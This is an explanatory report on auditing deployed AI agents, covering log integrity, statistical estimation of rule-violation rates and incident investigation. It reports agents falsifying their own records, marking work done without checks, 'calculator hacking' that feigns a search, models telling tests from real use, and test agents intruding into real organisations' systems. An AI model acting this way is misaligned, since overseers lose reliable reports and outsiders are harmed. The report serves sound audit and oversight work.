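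The result applies only when the verdict depends on the missing field. If the approval log is complete and contains no approvals that day, the auditor can find a breach without knowing which email an approval would have named. The auditor might also find the field elsewhere, such as in the mail server's records. The result also covers only rules that software can check. Whether an email contains more than the accountant needs is a question of judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on such judgements as an open problem.

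Companies usually make broad claims, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues propose that before anyone looks at the evidence, the company and the auditor agree on the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to test the claim, who writes those records, and how to decide whether the claim holds. One proven exception then contradicts the claim. Supporting it is harder, because the auditor also needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

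Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to use a separate authorisation server to approve a grant, which is a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the required grant never existed, and that email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may not have objected to the email.

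For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The researchers call this case "undecidable" because a grant may have existed even though no record of it survives. The auditor should still report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping. Otherwise, a company could do better by losing its logs than by keeping ones that show a breach. The office could go further and make a missing approval record a failure in its own right.

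### Protecting the log from changes

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | The log is, for example, an ordinary database table | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1. Append-only | People can add entries but not delete or reorder them | No cryptographic link ties the entries together |
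| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does | Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and rebuild the chain |
| 3. Signed | A digital signature lets an outsider verify entries without relying on the original system | The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start |

A company can guard against someone rebuilding the chain by regularly giving the chain's latest hash to an outside party, who can later check that the chain still contains it. But this does not protect records from edits made earlier. If the office's IT staff could edit the March log, signing it in April would protect it only from April onwards.

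Even level 3 doesn't show whether a record is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Hearsay*, a study of harnesses, the programs that run an agent, call its tools and write its log. They added a hash chain to one coding harness and made the harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

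SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left similar gaps in its logs without any sabotage. When it rejected a model's reply, for example because the reply contained several tool calls at once, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, 19 of 28 runs had such gaps, and the logs contained no sign of them. The experiments used coding tasks in an isolated test environment with no customers involved, but the missing rejections closely resemble the email agent's blocked attempt.

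Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. By majority vote, human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. A second AI reviewer may not help either. In a hypothetical case from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), internal auditors use another agent to recheck a purchasing agent's work. The second agent reads logs that an operator can rewrite, so the arrangement gets the lowest grade, the same as if the purchasing agent reported on itself.

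Adding a second record, not written by the harness, did help. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness of what passed between the harness and the model, then compared it with the harness's log. Items found only in the ledger were omissions from the log, and items found only in the log were inventions. On one set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

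The office already has a second record, because its mail server logs every email that passes through it, whether or not the agent does. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The auditor still cannot tell whether the agent broke the policy by sending the fourth, because a person may have used the account. The office should therefore give the agent its own account.

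A second record covers only what passes through the system that writes it. The mail server's log cannot show which customer record the agent opened, so the database needs its own log. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues also assume that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the people being audited. In a small office, the same IT manager may run the agent, the database and the mail server, so an outside party should hold copies of at least one log.

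Reliable records may also affect how agents behave. According to Market Business News, an October 2026 working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden concludes from theory that random inspections deter violations only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it.

### How close current systems come

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results from their own tools. The first comes from the scan of six open-source projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

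That is plausible but indirect, since a program can have a security hole and a thorough log. The count is also hard to interpret. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings when the researchers ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. Of the original 617 findings, only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

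Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by that same software, and the other thirteen had no append-only log. A language model made these judgements, quoting the code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The human check did not cover this question, so the finding deserves some caution. A company that uses one of these frameworks can also add its own records.

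Nian and colleagues also measured how much their program Aegis delays an agent. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so detailed logging need not slow an agent noticeably, although waiting for an employee's approval will. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It identifies the component that made a call more reliably than it identifies the chain of requests behind the call.

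If logs are lost, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text. One study made several agents leave a faint statistical pattern in their choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify them. With four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words). In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%. That may be little better than chance, since guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods tested managed only 0% to 4%.

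The method works only if someone has set it up before the agents write anything. It could help show which agent wrote a leaked sentence, but not which record the sentence came from or whether anyone had approved it. It also cannot repair a log that someone has altered.

### Claims of completion without a check

Logs can also mislead when they record an agent's claims as facts. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 real working sessions in which one developer used Microsoft's coding agent in the VS Code editor. It examined 893 episodes in which the agent changed code, with each episode running from one human instruction to the next. An estimated 23.4% of these episodes (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended with no independent check after the last change, such as running the program or a test. The agent also marked 322 to-do list items as completed after making edits, and 186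 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim.

The estimate depends on what counts as a check. The researchers' first set of rules labelled 42.1% of episodes as unverified. After the first author inspected samples and found checks that the rules missed, the figure fell to 25.1%, and a correction for the remaining errors gave 23.4%. The developer may have tested some of the code by hand, which the logs would not show. On the other hand, the prototype detected only that a check had run, not whether it passed. The study covers one developer and one product, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

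A log should also record requests separately from their results. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) had no record of success, and a log of requests alone would have made it look as if these edits had been made. The email agent's log should likewise have one entry for the agent's request to send an email and another for the mail server's acceptance of it. It should also mark "customer informed" as the agent's own statement until another record confirms it.

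### Privacy, trade secrets and retention

A log detailed enough to explain one leak can itself cause another. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Most were in the agent's messages or in the instructions it passed to tools, because the agent repeated secrets it had seen. The email agent's log could put customers' addresses, complaints and bank details in one place.

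Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. They mention selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashes as possible remedies, but have not established which would keep a log good enough for an audit. Khan and Kumar K S remove sensitive material before anything enters their ledger. The ledger contains no messages, file contents or detectable passwords, and is a fifth the size of the raw transcripts. However, a ledger without content could not show whether an email revealed a diagnosis.

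The office could reduce this conflict by storing content separately from the log of events. The log would hold identifiers and hashes, and the emails would go in an encrypted store that fewer people could access and where they would be deleted sooner. Deleting an email would then leave the hash chain intact. If a recipient later produced a copy, the auditor could hash it and confirm that it was the email the agent had sent. The office should use a secret key to hash short items such as postcodes, because otherwise anyone could hash every postcode and look for a match.

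Filling most of the gaps in the invented log would take very little extra personal data. The agent could record the customer's number each time it opens a record. The connector could record the type of each item it sends, such as "postcode", after checking that the value has the right form. Each approval could include the employee's own login and a hash of the email, and the filter could log every block. An auditor could then check whether all four rules were followed, and the log wouldn't need to hold a second copy of anybody's bank details.

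Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because the integrator may not want its prompts in a log that the office can read, and the supplier may feel the same about its replies. An auditor often needs to know only which version was running. Zhao and colleagues recommend that run records identify the versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate. The integrator could show the auditor the prompt in confidence, and a hash in the log would confirm that it was the prompt in use. This is not enough when the secret text is the suspected cause, because people outside the audit then have to trust the auditor's description of it.

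From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 require the providers and deployers of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a system could comply and still leave the approval question impossible to decide. An agent's use determines whether it counts as high-risk. An agent that sorts job applications probably would, unlike one that answers customers' emails.

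Six months may be too short for some complaints, and privacy may require deleting some content sooner. The cause of a leak can also occur long before the leak. In the coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, a median of 8.8 days passed between one session changing a file and another session reading it. If the email agent stored a note in its memory in January and disclosed it in March, the auditor would need the logs from both months. The office could keep the event log for a year, delete the text of routine emails after three months, and suspend deletion for any customer who complains.

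## Estimating how often a live system breaks a rule

With complete records, an auditor can establish whether one email broke a rule. A manager deciding whether to keep the agent running also needs to know how often it sends such emails. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem of monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty, where a constraint is a rule or limit the system should keep to. The uncertainty arises because auditors see only part of what happens, they may learn late or never whether an output was right, and the system keeps changing. They argue for this view but don't test it. Their approach implies that an auditor would define a violation, then draw a sample, label each case, estimate the rate, test whether the rate has changed and decide what to do.

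### Choosing what to count

A violation rate can change a great deal depending on its denominator. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) averages violations over tasks, and also suggests counting how often people step in, either per task or per step. If the email agent handles 1,000 tasks of 20 steps each and sends one improper email in ten of them, its violation rate is 1% per task but 0.05% per step. The integrator could halve the per-step rate by adding 20 harmless steps to each task. For the customers, the most useful rate is probably the share of emails that break a rule.

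The number of tasks an agent completes is a poor guide to how often it breaks a rule. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a test in which web agents managed code repositories and handled online purchases under a written policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

Software can check four of the office's rules on every email in March, so those rules need no sampling. The auditor has to sample only for the content rule (that an email contains nothing the recipient does not need), because checking it requires human judgement.

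### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 sessions at random from a large service and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only rates above 0.1%. A service with a million sessions a day could still have 1,000 violations a day. For any random sample of n sessions with no violations, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

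If the auditor had found three violations in the 3,000 sessions, the best estimate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%. If the office's agent sent 2,000 emails in March and the two reviewers find nothing wrong in a random 300, as many as 18 of the 2,000 could still contain an unnecessary personal detail.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they often are not. The 3,000 sessions might come from 100 users with 30 sessions each. In the extreme case where each user's sessions either all break the rule or all comply, the auditor has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. Sampling a few sessions from each of many users is usually better than sampling many sessions from a few users.

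The sample also has to come from a complete list. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that the software large audits need to pick out relevant data can introduce its own errors. Missing records can matter just as much. Anthropic found that its search for security incidents had left out a set of transcripts that contained one.

### Sampling risky actions more heavily

Reviewers who check a simple random sample spend most of their time on actions that could do little harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agents in real use, found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). A random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight irreversible ones.

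In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the cases into groups, samples the important ones more heavily, and weights each group's result by its share of all cases. Suppose 200 of the March emails went to new recipients and 1,800 to known ones. The reviewers read all 200 of the riskier emails and find six failures, then read a random 100 of the others and find none. The riskier emails are a tenth of the total, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.3%. Dividing the six failures by the 300 emails read would give 2%, which is too high because two-thirds of the emails read were from the riskier group.

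The auditor now knows the exact number of failures among emails to new recipients, but has learned less about the routine emails. Even if a sample of 100 routine emails contains no failures, there could still be about 50 among the other 1,800. This is a sensible trade if a leak to a stranger is much worse than an unnecessary detail sent to a regular customer.

Separate rates for different kinds of work also show differences that a single overall rate would hide. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing code use the same models in very different ways, and some tasks are more prone to violations than others.

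### Correcting a judge that makes mistakes

A million sessions are too many for people to read, so companies often use a language model as a judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions (its false alarm rate). If 0.1% of sessions contain a violation, a million sessions produce the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
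|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right, because clean sessions are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake greatly outnumber the real violations. A company that used the share of flagged sessions as its violation rate would report 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

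Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical screening. People label a set of cases that the judge has also labelled, which gives estimates of its sensitivity and false alarm rate. Then

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%.

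When violations are rare, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can greatly change the corrected rate. If the estimate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. At 1.1%, it would be negative. Estimating the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled clean sessions. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide, but that is far too wide for measuring a rate of 0.1%. Simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cover only true rates between 10% and 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small labelled sets can make corrected estimates unstable, and that labelled cases unlike the ones under test can bias them.

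When violations are rare, it is better to have people check a random subsample of the judge's decisions. If they check 1,000 of the 10,890 flags and confirm 83, the estimate is about 900 real violations among all the flags, with a 95% interval from roughly 720 to 1,090. This estimate doesn't require knowing the false alarm rate.

Violations are harder to count in the sessions the judge did not flag. People who check 1,000 of these sessions will probably find none, but there could still be nearly 3,000 missed violations. The auditor can therefore be confident only of a minimum number of violations. The auditor can learn more about the misses by planting known violations and counting how many the judge catches, although planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

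### Violation rates in live ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has published rates of this kind for real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A judge model checked the final reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

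The researchers also tried to forecast the rates for each new model. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the violations. Later they compared the forecast with the new model's violation rate in live use. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in violations per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
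|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

When the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Comparing the models' scores on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation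 and the real product.

The live figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Its false alarms must be very rare in some categories, because it flagged the previous model for extremist content less than once in 100,000 replies. The rates don't measure how many violations the judge missed. They also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who do not let OpenAI use their data, so they would be a poor estimate of how often the office's email agent breaks a rule.

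The study also gives a strong reason to measure live behaviour. The researchers had a model classify transcripts as tests or real use, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If the model under test can distinguish the two as easily, it may behave better in tests than it would with customers.

Outsiders without access to the logs can make similar forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outside researcher could therefore learn roughly which failures are common, but probably couldn't detect a moderate change in how often any of them occurs.

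### When the right answer arrives late or never

The reviewers can judge an email's content from the email and the customer's record, but other failures become visible only later. For example, a customer may discover in July that a stranger has known their address since March.

A system can appear to improve because some evidence about its recent behavior hasn't arrived yet. Suppose 40% of complaints about an email arrive within a month and the rest over the next five months. At the end of September, the office would have nearly all the complaints about March's emails but fewer than half of those about August's. The agent would seem to have improved even if nothing had changed. A fair comparison would count only complaints that arrive within 30 days of each email.

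Many failures never lead to a complaint, because the recipient of a misdirected email may delete it. The auditor can estimate how many go unreported by checking what share of the failures that the reviewers found independently also led to a complaint. If one in ten did, the complaints probably represent about a tenth of all failures. This works only if the complaints and the reviews cover similar emails.

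Some outcomes cannot be observed because the action was never taken. If an employee rejects a draft email, nobody learns whether sending it would have caused harm. Similarly, a lender cannot observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

### Checking every week

An office that keeps the agent running will want to repeat the estimate. Suppose it tests every week whether the violation rate has risen and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The office could require much stronger evidence each week, but it would then be slower to notice real problems and would have to fix the number of tests in advance. As *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains, an ordinary significance test assumes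 a sample size fixed beforehand, so testing repeatedly as data accumulate invalidates it.

Newer tests remain valid however often someone checks the data. They use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone betting against the hypothesis under test. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and large winnings are unlikely.

In the office, the hypothesis might be that at most 1% of emails break the content rule, and the bettor might suspect that 3% do. The bettor starts with 1 unit. After each reviewed email, the stake is multiplied by

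- 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3 if the email breaks the rule
- 0.97 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.98 if it does not

When the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. When the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, which *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses for the same purpose. The office can therefore check the stake as often as it likes and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

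The table shows what happens if the reviewers read 100 emails a week.

| Week | Emails that break the rule | Week's multiplier | Stake so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.73 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.42 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.73 | 63.2 |

The stake passes 20 during the fourth week, although no single week looks alarming. The idea predates its name. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test built from such ratios is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test without his rule for stopping early in favour of the hypothesis.

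E-values are also easy to combine. *Recipes for Calibration Checks* notes that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other. The office could run one bet per rule and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20.

A long good period makes the bettor slow to react to a sudden deterioration. Each week of 100 clean emails multiplies the stake by about 0.13, so almost nothing is left after a few good months. The usual remedy is to start new bets regularly. Methods that do this generally control the average time between false alarms, because a monitor that restarts forever will eventually raise one.

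The guarantee also fails if the hypothesis was never true of the live system. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied this kind of restarting method to real streams of forecasts, and it raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. Real data depart from the method's assumptions in ways unrelated to harm, so the mathematics was not at fault. Williams and colleagues found a similar instability at OpenAI. The rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during a single release than from one release to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

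*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* recommends running the monitor on data known to be clean and reporting how often it raises an alarm. The paper also found that the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, so the office should have a person look at the emails before it changes anything.

### Inputs, model or use

Once an alarm seems genuine, the auditor needs to know what changed. It may be the inputs (customers write about different things), the model or its scaffolding (someone replaced the weights or edited the prompt), or how people use the system (employees give the agent new tasks or supervise it less closely).

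A change in inputs can raise the overall rate of rule-breaking even if the agent treats every kind of email as before. Suppose it breaks a rule in 2% of replies to complaints and 0.1% of other replies. When complaints are 5% of the work, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If a faulty product raises their share to 20%, the overall rate rises to almost 0.5%. Measuring the rate separately for complaints and other emails would show that neither rate has changed.

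Credit models raise a similar difficulty, because a recession can increase defaults without making the model any worse at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the borrowers who defaulted fit the model's predictions.

To check whether the model has changed, the office can run the same set of old emails through the agent in a test environment every week. If the replies change noticeably, the model or its scaffolding has probably changed. If they stay the same while the rate of violations in live use rises, the cause is more likely to be a change in the inputs or in how people use the agent.

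Even the integrator may not know when the model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 live connections to models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods. They counted a change only if the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to that connection's usual variation.

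The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 connections, an average of 0.86 per connection per year. None were on the 19 connections to OpenAI. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined said it makes changes regularly. In separate experiments with altered copies of five small models, the method could often detect a single step of extra training. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives tested.

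Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, so some may be false alarms, and the strict threshold probably missed others. The method doesn't show whether a change came from the model or from the machines it runs on, or whether it affected safety. It also needs a provider that shares the probabilities, and only 23% of the working connections on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case of a user who can see only the model's answers. The office can look for changes at almost no cost, and detecting one is a good reason to draw a new sample of emails.

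### Growing reliance and unequal errors

Use of a system often changes gradually, and no single transcript shows the change. Anthropic studied agent autonomy using 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45.

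Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The figures are also consistent with experienced users attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The data do not show whether the interruptions caught the mistakes that mattered.

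The study's other figures have a similar limit. Claude classified 73% of the actions as involving a person in some way. Staff who checked the classifications found that some of these actions involved no one, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic also could not link its customers' separate requests into complete tasks, or always tell a real action from a simulated one.

Heavy use alone is not evidence of harm. Later data from Anthropic showed average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which could mean that people depend on it too much or that it is useful. A falling rate of human intervention is also ambiguous. The employees who approve emails may intervene less because the drafts have improved or because they no longer read them.

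The office could distinguish these explanations by planting errors. Once a week, the integrator could add a wrong detail to a few drafts addressed to test accounts and record how many of the errors employees catch. If they catch 90% in January and 50% in June, they are relying too much on the agent, even if no customer has complained. To find out whether employees are losing skills, the office could give the agent to randomly chosen teams first and later compare how well those teams and the rest answer difficult letters without it.

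Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes treating such effects as limits that engineers monitor and managers enforce. His list includes reliance, trust and cognitive offloading, which is the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. He also gives a limit for unequal errors:

|FNRₐ − FNR_b| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, which in a hospital might be the share of urgent patients whom a system marks as not urgent. The subscripts a and b are two groups of patients, and ε, which someone has to choose, is the largest difference between their rates that the hospital will accept. If the difference exceeds ε, someone has to investigate or return to an earlier version of the system. Basir illustrates this design with examples, so it remains to be seen how well it works in practice.

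Such gaps are hard to measure in small groups. Suppose 30 of the 300 emails in the office's random sample were in languages other than English. If all 300 are clean, the auditor can conclude that the overall rate is probably below 1%, but the rate among non-English emails could be as high as 9.5%. The auditor might therefore not notice that a filter misses account numbers in Polish emails. To get the same precision for customers who write in other languages, the reviewers would need to read about 300 of their emails. The office might also not know which group a customer belongs to, and may have good privacy reasons not to ask.

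### Turning an estimate into a decision

The office should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any. Every email that breaks the content rule is a violation, but the rate helps to decide whether the agent can keep sending emails on its own. If the office sets a limit of 1% and the reviewers read 300 randomly chosen emails, the possible results are as follows.

| Failures in 300 emails | Conclusion at 95% confidence | Action |
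|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1% | The agent continues |
| 1 to 6 | The rate could be on either side of 1% | An employee approves every email while the reviewers read more |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1% | The manager suspends the agent |

The range in the middle row is wide because 300 emails is a small sample. One failure gives an estimate of 0.33%, but does not prove that the rate is below the limit. If an office treated every inconclusive result as a pass, it could pass more easily by taking small samples. Reviewers who keep reading emails until the answer is clear should use a sequential test like the one above, because they are checking the results repeatedly as the sample grows.

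Repairs have to be quick, and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that a company cannot retrain a model each time a live audit finds a fault. The office would more likely narrow the agent's permissions or change the order in which the filter and the template run. The office then needs a new sample, because the old one was taken before the repair.

### What a larger sample cannot settle

Some acts are so harmful that they should be prevented before anyone estimates how often they happen. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. They suggest sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and then adjusting the estimate to account for this. This would help with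 known dangers, but not if a new tool makes possible a failure that no past conversation could have triggered. If the email agent could delete the whole customer database, the office should remove that permission instead of estimating how often the agent would use it.

A judge can also miss unknown kinds of failure, because it usually looks for what someone has described to it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4. They found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That bound assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search would detect any that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for the second assumption is weak. The search detected calculator hacking in simulated conversations with an earlier model, but the behaviour was fairly common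 and the researchers already knew about it by then.

More data also cannot resolve a disagreement about the criterion, like the one over COMPAS. The office's reviewers might disagree about whether a reply to a customer's accountant needs to mention why the refund was late. Four of the 300 emails fail if the reason is needed, and 30 fail if it is not. The auditor can report both rates with their confidence intervals and let the privacy officer choose between them.

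## Investigating an incident

A random sample of 300 emails would probably have missed the one that led to the complaint. An investigation starts from a known harm, works back to its causes and looks for other cases of the same failure. The office has to preserve the evidence, search for related cases, put events in order, test competing explanations, and report what it found and what it could not check. These steps overlap because a newly found case can change the timeline, and testing a new explanation can require more records.

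The best documented investigations of 2026 concern incidents that happened during tests and involved no customers. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was investigating itself, but it had the models, the transcripts and plenty of time. The outsiders who studied the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face were more independent, but they had much less time and much less access to the models and transcripts.

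### Preserving the evidence

The office first has to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. It can do both by suspending the agent's permission to send emails, whereas clearing the agent's memory or editing its prompt would make the leak harder to explain. The office should then halt routine deletion, copy the logs to a place where neither the agent nor its usual administrators can alter them, and ask the integrator to keep the same version of the model available. It should also get a copy of the email from the recipient before asking them to delete it.

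Even a large company's records can be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software environments had been resetting. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

Some agents had also falsified their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were small tests and easy to spot, although better ones would have been harder to notice. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five agents tried to tamper with their records, but the researchers' 20% figure is for expressed interest. An October entry in METR's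 *Updates* (2026) recommends that companies treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Searching for related cases

Anthropic began looking for intrusions by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, as PBS reported. It announced three intrusions on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

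The search behind that announcement covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth intrusion. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to publish quickly. The intrusion happened in January, and nobody noticed it for about seven months.

The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to read. Anthropic selected tests that it believed could have reached the internet, but the intrusions had happened because people were wrong about which tests could. A search that relies on the same mistaken belief that led to an incident can easily miss the affected tests.

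The second search avoided most of this problem by starting with about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or greater severity.

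This is good evidence that there was no large group of similar cases, but it doesn't prove there were only four. Finding the four again is a fairly easy test, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Claude may also have misjudged some of the 9.2 million, and the result doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

Related cases often share a component. The same outside partner built all four of Anthropic's tests. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs, and in each the model mistook the same real company for the target. Inside that company's system, the model found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents left behind. An affected organisation may therefore hold evidence of intrusions that the investigator doesn't know about.

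METR (2026) also had reason to check its own tests, and in August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. The office could likewise search every email the agent has sent since the last change to its filter or template, including those nobody complained about. It should first check that the search finds the email it already knows about.

### Putting events in order

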